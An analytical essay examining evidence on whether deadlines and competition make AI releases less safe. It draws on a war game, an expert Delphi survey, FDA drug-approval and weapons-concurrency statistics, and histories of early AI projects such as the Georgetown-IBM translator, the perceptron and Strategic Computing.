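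On each turn, a team divides its research effort between projects, which can include safety research, and chooses up to two other actions. It can keep some of this secret. When a team is ready to deploy the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team the option to delay deployment over safety concerns, but no team took it. Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but they often ignored it until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

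Many of these players knew about the risks from their own work, so ignorance is not a good explanation. Some teams paused development earlier in the game, before they reached the most advanced AI, and this often prevented a disaster. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one of them usually broke the agreement.

But the game's rules encouraged racing. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted, and they gave the teams conditions for winning. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, so a team that delayed would probably not have won, and nobody had to live with the consequences of a bad roll. The designers also decided the results of many actions on the spot. They wrote the paper themselves, partly from memory, and had written reports for only 17 of the 43 games.

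Another problem with using role-play as evidence is that someone playing a chief executive acts on a belief about how chief executives behave. If players think that AI companies neglect safety under pressure, they will play them that way, and the results will reflect that belief whether or not it is accurate.

### How 272 experts rated competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

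The panel considered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those in which they claimed expertise. Sixty-eight experts rated competitive dynamics. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

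Experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The margins were small, with false information fifth at 3.44. On average, experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, compared with about 21% for each of the other two top risks.

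They also estimated the risks if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell to about 7%, compared with 12% for dangerous capabilities and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues warn that large reductions may partly reflect high starting points. That does not explain this case well, since the estimate for competitive dynamics started lower than the one for weapons and cyberattacks and fell by at least as much. The panel may have thought that competitive dynamics were easier to control.

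Competition looked less important when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. The weapons and cyberattacks category came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, and competitive dynamics was not among the top five. One reason may be that people who specialise in a risk tend to worry about it more. Another may be that some experts see competition mainly as a cause of other risks. One described it as "upstream" of many of them, and an expert with this view might choose cyberattacks rather than the competition that led to them.

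In their written comments, the experts argued mostly from incentives and analogies. One predicted that companies would release models they knew to be harmful, as car and chemical companies had done with their products, and expected the pressure to be stronger in AI because the winner takes everything. Another linked competition to a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, reasoning that companies compete to keep users engaged, but gave no evidence about how OpenAI made its design decisions. A more optimistic expert thought that developers could reduce the pressure to race by forming a jointly owned insurance company that would set minimum standards and police its members. Saeri and colleagues published five comments on competitive dynamics, and none of them identifies a launch that a developer brought forward because of a rival.

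The percentages may be unreliable even as forecasts. The panel members were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate prediction, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do.

### When experts repeat the theory

The Delphi study did not ask experts whether racing makes AI less safe, though its results seem to confirm that it does. The definition that experts read already included this effect, describing developers or states competing for advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems." A sceptic could have put all 100 points on negligible harm, but the wording encouraged experts to assume the effect existed and estimate only its size.

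Experts also learn from theory. Race models have circulated among AI risk specialists since at least 2013, and anyone who has absorbed them will tend to expect corner-cutting whether or not they have seen any. A survey reporting that most experts expect it can then look like independent support for the models, when the answers partly reflect the models' influence. Discussion between rounds can strengthen that influence. One expert revised their scores after reading other people's comments and concluding that many severe harms could be traced back to competition. Anonymity stops a famous theorist from swaying the panel by reputation, but a familiar argument can still spread.

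The studies in this section also share authors. The Anh Han helped develop one of the main race models and co-wrote both the race experiment and the Delphi study, many of whose authors sat on its panel. Alexander Saeri led the Delphi study and the session in which the *Intelligence Rising* facilitators pooled their recollections. Fernández Domingos and Han cite both of those papers when they describe AI development as a race, and Saeri and colleagues cite Armstrong and colleagues' race model to explain why developers have too little reason to slow down. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers.

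The experts may still be right, and some may know of rushed launches that never became public. But only nine panel members said they worked for a leading AI company, so few were in a position to observe release decisions. A more informative survey would ask people who had worked on a release whether anyone shortened or cancelled a test, what reason that person gave, and whether a rival's plans changed the launch date. Employees who resign or sign petitions over safety can sometimes answer these questions, but people who were satisfied with a release have less reason to come forward.

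## Statistics from drug approval and weapons buying

Like AI developers, drug regulators and defence ministries must decide whether a product is ready. They have made hundreds of these decisions, some against a deadline or before the end of testing, and they keep dated records of them and of many of the failures that followed. A survey of people who had worked on AI releases would depend on their memories and their willingness to talk. AI has few comparable records apart from the recall data on medical devices. No regulator publishes a full list of AI releases with their planned dates and the faults that users later found.

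### Drug reviews against the clock

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA the results of its trials. FDA reviewers decide whether to approve the drug, for which uses, at what dose and with what warnings on the label. Hurried reviewers can therefore approve a dangerous drug, or approve a useful one with the wrong dose or a missing warning.

In 1992, after years of complaints from patients' groups and drug companies about delay, Congress set deadlines for the FDA's drug reviews. Companies began to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, it had to complete nine out of ten reviews on time, which meant within six months for priority drugs, those that offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and within 12 months for the rest, shortened to ten after 1997. If the agency missed these targets, it could lose tens of millions of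 dollars for staff.

Review deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the approval rate in each month of review among drugs still waiting, relative to a baseline. For standard drugs under the 12-month limit, the rate was 0.4 in the tenth month and 11.7 in the twelfth. After the limit moved to ten months, it was 7.8 in the tenth month and 3.8 in the twelfth. Before 1992, the rate peaked in neither month. Reviewers' doubts about a drug are unlikely to have been resolved after exactly 12 months in 1996 and exactly ten in 1999, so the deadline itself must have moved many of these decisions.

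### Were the hurried drugs less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label.

The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes, and Carpenter agreed. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed "a whole bunch" of them. The corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The risk near a deadline was now three times as high, down from nearly five.

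These percentages represent about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so the result depended on the handful of warnings in dispute. If further checks had removed four of the 13, the comparison would have been 10% against 5%, and the difference would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using data on 337 drugs. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year of application. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. The FDA and the manufacturers also issued more safety alerts about them. There was no significant difference in whether the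 maker later stopped selling some form of the drug. The estimates are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Based on the standard errors, the plausible range for the odds ratio is about 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

The study also offers a partial explanation. Reviewers usually settle the label's wording at the end of a review, when the FDA also consults outside advisers about difficult cases. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about having too little time for this work. Carpenter and colleagues found that outside advisers reviewed a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines took effect. They also found fewer such reviews for drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was significant in only one of their two models.

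Three FDA officials, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, then challenged the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that it had left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added plausible confounders, the link between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had also written the FDA's reply to the 2008 paper. The officials were defending their own agency's decisions, and Carpenter his own finding, which he had already had to correct once.

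Confounding is a serious concern. Reviewers may approve an easy application early but debate a drug with a troubling side effect until the last week. Such drugs would have more problems later even if nobody had hurried. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on another study by FDA officials, which found that drugs with a boxed warning at approval were nearly four times as likely to receive further ones. Carpenter and colleagues did not adjust for existing warnings. The officials also noted that priority drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept more risk, but the 2012 paper had already adjusted for priority status. It also compared the deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed. The deadline drugs did worse, even though the earlier drugs had been difficult enough to take as long to review.

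Later work by other researchers makes it less likely that there is no link at all between deadline approvals and safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Nicholas Downing and others, followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, these drugs had three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications from the FDA (Brennan 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). Downing and others found that drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events (margin of error 1.2 to 3.1). Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, so a short review is not dangerous in itself, and some drugs are probably just easy to judge. This also strengthens the suspicion that drugs still under review at the deadline are the difficult ones. Many of these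 drugs were also in Carpenter's data, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months, although no law required this. Approvals also jumped in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in places where people do not celebrate those holidays. Christmas and these other holidays have no obvious connection with how difficult a drug is to judge. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

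Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same kinds of disease approved that year. The difference was clearly statistically significant in Europe but only marginally so in the United States. December drugs were no more novel than others, and drugs that would have been due in December under the normal timetable had no extra reports. Companies therefore seem unlikely to have been steering their worst drugs towards a busy month. Adverse effect reports also increased with the workload. When December's share of the year's approvals rose by nine percentage points, reports per December drug in the United States rose by about 10%.

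Reports of side effects are a rough measure, because widely used drugs get more of them and the drug may not have caused the reported effect. The American results persisted when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the size of each drug's market.

The finding that approvals bunch together still holds, since the critics disputed the safety results and not the timing. A link between hurried approval and later harm is likely but not established, and the true increase in serious problems is probably closer to twofold than to the fivefold first reported.

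Cohen and colleagues estimate that the year-end rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but this counts only the harm, so it doesn't show whether the deadlines hurt patients overall. Patients also die waiting for drugs that work, and if regulators are normally too cautious, a laxer review could save more people than it kills. Even then, as Cohen and colleagues point out, relaxing the standard only in December would make no sense.

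### Why armies build weapons before they have tested them

Weapons buyers often start production before development and testing are complete, a practice called concurrency. In *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, Glass (1988) classed 13 of 31 major programmes as highly concurrent. Buyers usually do this to get a weapon sooner, so that it can meet a new threat and has more years of use before it becomes obsolete. Concurrency can also save money, because engineers who design a weapon can work alongside those who build it, and a shorter programme has lower overheads. Glass also mentions self-interested motives. Managers may want to still be there when the weapon is delivered, and contractors want the government to commit production money as early as possible.

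*Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009), written for the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, reports further reasons that officials gave in interviews. A shipyard that stands idle between design and construction loses skilled workers, who may be hard to replace. Some planners also underestimate the risk. The paper cites a 1998 survey of risk analysts in the Pentagon and industry, in which 44% of the estimated ranges of risk were intuitive judgements and managers ignored 18% of unfavourable assessments. The survey does not show whether deadlines were the reason.

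A fault found after production has begun is expensive to fix, because the factory may have to stop while engineers change the design, and the army has to rebuild the weapons it already owns. The US Army began producing its DIVAD air defence gun well before it had finished testing. The tests raised doubts about whether the gun worked, especially at long range, and by the time the programme ended in 1985 the Army had bought 146 of them. But the government approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field tests began, and the missile still met its most critical goals without significant extra cost or delay.

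### What the weapons statistics found

Glass tried to find out which of these stories was typical by studying 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the troops. Glass measured concurrency as the share of initial operational testing time that planners had scheduled for after the decision to start production. In operational testing, ordinary users try out a weapon in realistic conditions.

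| Operational testing left until after production approval | Programmes | Average unit cost, compared with original estimate | Average delay, as share of planned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% or more | 4 | 288% | 50% |
| 33% to 66% | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Less than 33% | 5 | 193% | 59% |

Programmes with more concurrency had larger cost overruns on average, but concurrency accounted for only about 14% of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. The Copperhead artillery shell cost more than five times its original estimate. Without it, the most concurrent group would average 208%, less than the middle group. The CH-53 helicopter, which had no planned concurrency, had the longest delay. With only 14 programmes, the weak correlation between concurrency and cost growth could easily be due to chance.

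Glass also cites a Pentagon advisory board's 1977 review of 62 programmes. The board found no correlation between concurrency and whether a programme met its cost, schedule or performance goals, but it did not publish detailed data.

Birchler and colleagues had better cost data on 28 programmes. They adjusted for inflation and for changes in the number of weapons ordered, since the cost per weapon falls as a factory builds more. They expected both too little and too much concurrency to raise costs, but found neither effect. When they divided the programmes at 30% planned concurrency, purchase costs grew by about 110% on average for those below the line, compared with 50% for the others, with one extreme case excluded. But Birchler and colleagues chose the 30% line after looking at the data, so this result needs confirmation on other programmes.

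The measure of concurrency was also crude. It was the share of research and development money that fell in the same years as production money. This overstated concurrency when an aircraft programme spent research money on a model it would build a decade later, and understated it when a ship was waiting for a radar that another programme was still developing. Errors like these make a real relationship harder to detect.

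Both studies also left out weapons that never reached service, so neither could include DIVAD, one of the best-known failures blamed on concurrency. Birchler and colleagues acknowledge that if concurrency causes cancellations, their results are biased in its favour. Managers may also start production early only on designs they trust and test the risky ones first. The two groups would then have similar results even if starting production early made any given weapon worse.

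The US government's audit office, the GAO, was much more critical. In testimony to Congress in May 1990, summarised in *Weapon Systems* (1990), it cited its own reports on systems that went into production before passing critical tests and then did not perform as the Pentagon intended. These cases show that the danger is real but not how common it is, because auditors tend to investigate programmes that are already in trouble. The GAO added that the security environment had changed enough for the Pentagon to wait. The benefit of deploying a weapon early depends on the threat, so a schedule that made sense in 1980 could be reckless by 1990.

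Pentagon policy has changed repeatedly, with little guidance from the statistics. After trouble with the C-5 transport aircraft and other programmes in the 1960s, the Pentagon adopted a "fly before buy" policy in 1969. By 1977 its advisers were worried about delay and recommended a return to concurrency, in which production begins before testing is finished. Ten years later Congress compromised by letting major programmes begin production at a low rate but not go further until they had completed initial operational testing. This rule requires enough testers, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office.

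### Cost overruns and danger to users

These statistical studies measured money and time, not deaths or injuries among soldiers, and both are poor guides to danger. An army that pays to fix a fault in every weapon it owns goes far over budget but has safer weapons than an army that stays within budget because it never noticed the fault. The Patriot missile system had 83% of its initial operational testing planned for after production approval, and it cost two and a half times the original estimate, but no one would have learned from either figure about the software fault behind the deaths at Dhahran in 1991.

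The null results therefore count against the claim that concurrency usually wastes money, at least for weapons that reach service. They provide almost no evidence about whether it kills people. The audit office's cases are more relevant to that question, because soldiers may rely on a weapon that does not work, but a weapon can also fall short of what its buyers wanted without hurting anybody. Despite their problems, the drug studies are better evidence on harm, because they count warnings, withdrawals and injuries to patients.

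### Applying the evidence to AI releases

The time pressure at the end of a drug review has a close parallel in AI. Outside testing and the writing of the system card also come late, when a company may already have chosen a launch date, and shortening the evaluation is an easy way to meet it. The drug studies give a reason to look for damage in these late steps first. They also suggest that pressure need not come from greed or rivalry. FDA reviewers earn nothing from a drug's sales, and in December they face no penalty either, yet dates still appear to affect their decisions. An AI company that sets its own launch date and collects the revenue has more reason to hurry than they do.

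The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. A developer can change a hosted model in an afternoon, whereas an approved drug stays chemically the same for decades, so a fault in the model may do less damage before somebody fixes it. Open-weight models are the exception because they are harder to withdraw than a drug.

Faults in drugs also take longer to come to light than many AI models stay in use. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence. Among the 36 that later needed a safety action, such as a new warning, the median time to the first one was 2.2 years. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more authority to demand studies after approval, but AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that the overall time to a first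 safety action did not change. A similar study of AI would need someone to keep recording faults in models after their developers had replaced them.

Statistics of this kind also detect only fairly common harms. With 88 hurried drugs and 226 others, researchers could detect a rise in the rate of harm from 5% to 15%, but not from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The second rise would matter a great deal if the harm were a catastrophe affecting people who never used the product. A few hundred AI releases without a catastrophe would not rule out such a risk.

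Concurrency is harder to apply to AI, because nearly every developer keeps working on a model after releasing it. Patches are also so cheap that cost overruns would reveal even less than they do for weapons. Congress's compromise, which allows only a small production run until the tests are complete, resembles a staged release. It protects the buyer from owning hundreds of faulty guns, but the first crews still have to use any faulty ones from the small run.

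Glass proposed that, for its most important concurrent programmes, the Pentagon also draw up a plan with as little concurrency as possible and update it as the work went on. Analysts could then compare what happened with what a slower schedule would have involved. Before a release, an AI developer could similarly list the further tests it would run if it had another three months. If a fault appeared later, an investigator could check whether one of those tests would have found it.

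## AI projects promised or sold early, 1954 to the early 1990s

In several early AI projects, people promoted a system long before it could do what they had promised, usually because they needed money from a government agency. Historians who study single projects can sometimes tell why people hurried, because they have read the contracts and interviewed the people who set the dates. Records of drug approvals and weapons purchases rarely show this.

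### A translation machine with 250 words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations. One read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page the next day. IBM and Georgetown University had built the program, which used six grammar rules and a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings.

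Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how the translation program worked. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, along with numerical codes. The first code selected a rule, and the rule made the computer look for another code in a neighbouring word or ending. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". The computer chose "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule then translated the ending as "of" and put it before the noun.

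The team had picked sentences that suited these rules. None was a question or contained a negative or a second clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most of the 60 or so sentences described processes in organic chemistry, and with a bigger dictionary the program could have translated others built the same way. Reporters preferred the 20 or so sentences on subjects such as politics, law and military affairs. The team had written special dictionary entries for these sentences, and the entries would have been no use for translating anything else. Hutchins therefore accepts that the chemistry translations were genuine, but not that the program could have grown into a general translator.

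Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that machines might translate important areas of several languages within "five, perhaps three, years". According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Dostert also cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. Many newspapers copied passages from IBM's press release word for word.

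Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract research money, and it eventually did. For more than two years, no agency gave Georgetown official support. Soviet researchers had seen reports of the demonstration, and by early 1956 they had a similar prototype ready to show. That June, Georgetown received a National Science Foundation grant, and people at the time thought the Soviet work had prompted it. The money actually came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a friend of Dostert's. Within months, the Georgetown researchers had abandoned the coding method they used in 1954.

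In 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which all funded machine translation, set up a committee called ALPAC to decide whether it was worth the money. The committee's 1966 report, as summarised in *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), found no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. An Air Force unit took 109 days to process a document with its translation system, including editing and production, while documents it sent to outside contractors took at least 65 days. There was no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

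The committee also printed samples from four recent systems, followed by sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older ones were easier to read. The comparison was unfair, because the 1954 program had been written to translate those particular sentences, while the later systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. The staged demonstration had helped raise money for the field, but 12 years later it made more serious work seem worse than what had come before.

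Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for about 20 years and made an interest in machine translation "almost shameful", but he thinks people exaggerate its effect. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and three other university projects had ended between 1962 and 1964. Two more continued into the 1970s. A laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a European nuclear research centre in Italy were already using Georgetown's systems. ALPAC would probably have found the same poor translations and underused translators even if Dostert had never invited the press, although the agencies might have spent and expected less.

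### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron, a machine that learns to sort images by adjusting the connections between simple artificial neurons. According to Rosenblatt, the laboratory had worked on the idea for more than a year before the Office of Naval Research began supporting it in July 1957.

The press saw Rosenblatt's perceptron demonstrated in Washington on 7 July 1958. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* reports that a five-ton IBM computer at the Weather Bureau simulated the perceptron, in place of a purpose-built machine, and performed a very simple image-recognition task. Rosenblatt nevertheless claimed that it would be possible to build brains that could reproduce on an assembly line and "would be conscious of their existence", according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial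 intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The hardware version, the Mark I, filled a room and had a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

A perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some very simple distinctions. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, and should answer "yes" only when exactly one input is 1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so *t* cannot be negative. When only one input is 1, the answer should be "yes", so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Because *t* is not negative, their sum is also greater than *t*, and the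 perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1, however much it is trained.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a mathematical critique addressing such limits in 1969. According to IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, funding for neural networks fell, and Rosenblatt's death in 1971 set the field back further.

There is little evidence that pressure caused this failure. The Navy had already been funding Rosenblatt for a year, so he did not need the demonstration to win its support, although publicity may have helped to keep it. Further tests before the event might have revealed the limit but would not have removed it, because it came from the design. Networks with more layers, including today's language models, can overcome it. Rosenblatt had chosen a promising line of research but made absurd claims about its progress.

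### Choosing projects that Congress would pay for

Between 1983 and 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme to create intelligent machines. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes a dispute over how to sell the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and conceived the programme, wanted to fund better chips, computers and AI, then see what uses emerged. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products they could picture.

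In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had a colleague, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan. The new version emphasized one product for each service. The Army would get the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot scout. The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, an electronic adviser in the cockpit, and the Navy would get a battle-management system to help commanders plan. Cooper also wanted dates and milestones. Kahn thought nobody could schedule a breakthrough, and he agreed to supply the dates and milestones only if the report named no author.

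Kahn objected to these promises, and an essay by the Good Science Project concludes that Cooper also understood how uncertain the research was. Cooper wanted dates anyway because he thought DARPA could not get the money without them. The plan also called for work on the products to start at about the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible, an extreme form of the concurrency common in weapons buying.

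### The Autonomous Land Vehicle and its demonstrations

The vehicle's targets were ambitious even for the programme. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager in charge, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and added about 20%. The researchers protested, and the two sides compromised.

The Army's interest was mixed. According to the Good Science Project, its leaders saw no urgent need for a robot vehicle and did not commit money to the early work. But *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985), written at two Army organisations, describes growing interest and a partnership between DARPA and the Army's tank command. It also acknowledges that the laboratories thought the technology immature, and it lists a demonstration for every year up to 1990. The table compares some of these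 plans with what happened.

| Year | Planned demonstration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h | Achieved |
| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | Successful road demonstration in June, before engineers had added the obstacle software |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h | A cross-country test in summer; in November, a road run averaging 14 km/h, with plastic bins to avoid |
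| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h | DARPA cancelled the project in April |
| 1990 | 50 km of roads at up to 50 km/h, and 20 km of woodland | Not attempted |

The defence company Martin Marietta won the contract to build the vehicle in August 1984. DARPA then added a demonstration for May 1985, which Roland and Shiman suggest may have been timed for budget hearings in Congress. With nine months to prepare, the company bought mostly ready-made parts. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in just under 18 minutes, slower than a person walks. Some of the research groups that were supposed to supply its vision software did not have contracts until that August, and three waited until 1986.

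Getting the software to see the road was much harder than anyone had expected. It was confused by shadows, patches of new asphalt, mud from other vehicles and, in autumn, low sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface. The engineers responded by writing programs for the next demonstration instead of for roads in general. One program treated the ground as flat. Another, for avoiding obstacles, was so specialised that its makers could not test it in a car park.

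The vehicle was also supposed to be a laboratory where university researchers could test risky ideas, but preparing for demonstrations left little time for this. The engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University worried that the programme was sacrificing science to "engineering and demos". In November 1987, the day after the vehicle's best performance, his colleague Takeo Kanade told a visiting review panel that much of the company's effort went into looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones, and five months later it cancelled the project, whose first phase had cost more than $13 million.

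Thorpe and Kanade were not neutral, because Carnegie Mellon had its own robot van, Navlab. But Roland and Shiman also conclude that the demonstrations stifled research, and their account draws on records and interviews from several sides.

Navlab worked on the same problem, also with DARPA money, but it could run slowly and fail in private. In 1991 its researchers still thought that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, so the 1990 targets would probably have been out of reach even without the yearly demonstrations. But the demonstrations did displace research that might have been useful later. Carnegie Mellon kept improving its vehicles, and a later one reached 100 km/h on a highway.

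### The cockpit adviser and the Navy's planning system

The Pilot's Associate had more support from its intended user, the Air Force, which largely ran the project. The contractors, including Lockheed and McDonnell, paid half of the development costs because they hoped the project would help them win a contract for a new fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised a simulated pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. The Air Force was pleased and aimed to have a version in aircraft within three years.

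By 1991 it was clear that this would not happen. The system's separate programs sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and it could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres. Two Air Force officers on the project wrote that the system "often needed nonexistent technology". The promise was premature, but no pilot had to rely on the system in combat, because the Air Force tested it but never put it into service.

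The Navy let users try its battle-management system much earlier, with better results. DARPA's contractors set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The system received the same data as the headquarters, but the contractors isolated it so that it could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried it and reported problems, which the developers fixed. The first part arrived in June 1986. By 1987 the system could do some planning tasks in 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours, according to the Good Science Project, and the Navy was soon using it to help monitor ships in the Pacific. A related system went to sea for six months in 1986, although it could not yet keep up with events.

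All three projects came from the same plan and faced the same political pressure, so pressure alone does not explain why only one succeeded. The Navy's system had an easier task because it used data that the headquarters already collected, while the land vehicle had to interpret camera images. The Navy system's users also wanted it and could find its faults without relying on it.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

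An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists, typically in the form "if X is true, conclude Y". By the early 1980s such programs could identify molecules and suggest medical diagnoses, and companies hurried to buy or sell them. Many ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

Writing the rules was slow. Acquiring 475 of them for MYCIN, a medical system, took 20 person-years, and the work had to start again for each new subject. Two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, proposed to get around this for DARPA with general tools, or "shells", that a customer could fill with rules on any subject. IntelliCorp promised a shell that would plan, consider hypothetical situations and explain its conclusions. No one had combined all these abilities in one program. The company, then under an earlier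 name, was running out of money when it launched its first shell in late 1983. In 1984 DARPA awarded IntelliCorp $1.3 million and budgeted $1.8 million for Teknowledge's first two years.

Neither company delivered what it had promised. Teknowledge's tool came late and lacked important features. IntelliCorp's researchers each worked on their own part of the new shell, and the parts did not fit together. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had argued that expert systems succeeded because of clever programming for narrow tasks, not because of any general principle. He told both companies to expect no further support for their tools once their contracts ended. The companies survived by building systems for individual customers.

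Roland and Shiman blame the wider slump partly on companies that could not bring out products as fast as their investors expected. Lisp machines, however, were working computers that lost their market because new general-purpose workstations had become more powerful. Counting their makers' collapse as a result of selling unfinished AI therefore exaggerates the harm done by early release.

### XCON and DART

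The boom also rested on real successes. In 1980 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon delivered the first version of XCON to the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment. The company used it every day to work out which components each customer's order needed, and by the mid-1980s estimated that it was saving $40 million a year. Digital Equipment made this estimate itself, but as the program's user it had little reason to keep one that got its orders wrong.

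XCON had one narrow job, and its owner employed people who knew the right answers. Neither was true of an expert-system shell meant for any customer and any subject. XCON's success may have made the later disappointment worse, because successes like it encouraged companies to buy expert systems for less suitable tasks.

DART, a tool for planning military transport, was one of the last products of Strategic Computing. Planners had to work out which ships and aircraft would carry each unit, how to load them and where delays would occur. They did most of this by hand, and a major move could take weeks to plan. DART cut the planning time to hours and could produce several alternative plans. In 1990, after Iraq occupied Kuwait, the US military used DART, still a prototype, to help move an army corps from Europe to the Gulf. DARPA had decided to fund the project at most about a year earlier.

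Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the war was worth everything DARPA had spent on AI during Strategic Computing. They give no calculation, so the claim is better evidence of how highly people thought of DART than of what it saved. DART was still a good candidate for early use because the planners urgently needed help, their existing method was very slow, and they could inspect a plan before anyone loaded a ship.

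### What the failures cost

In these cases, promising too much usually led to disappointment and lost funding. Investors and government agencies lost money, and researchers lost grants, including some who had never exaggerated. None of the accounts reports an injury.

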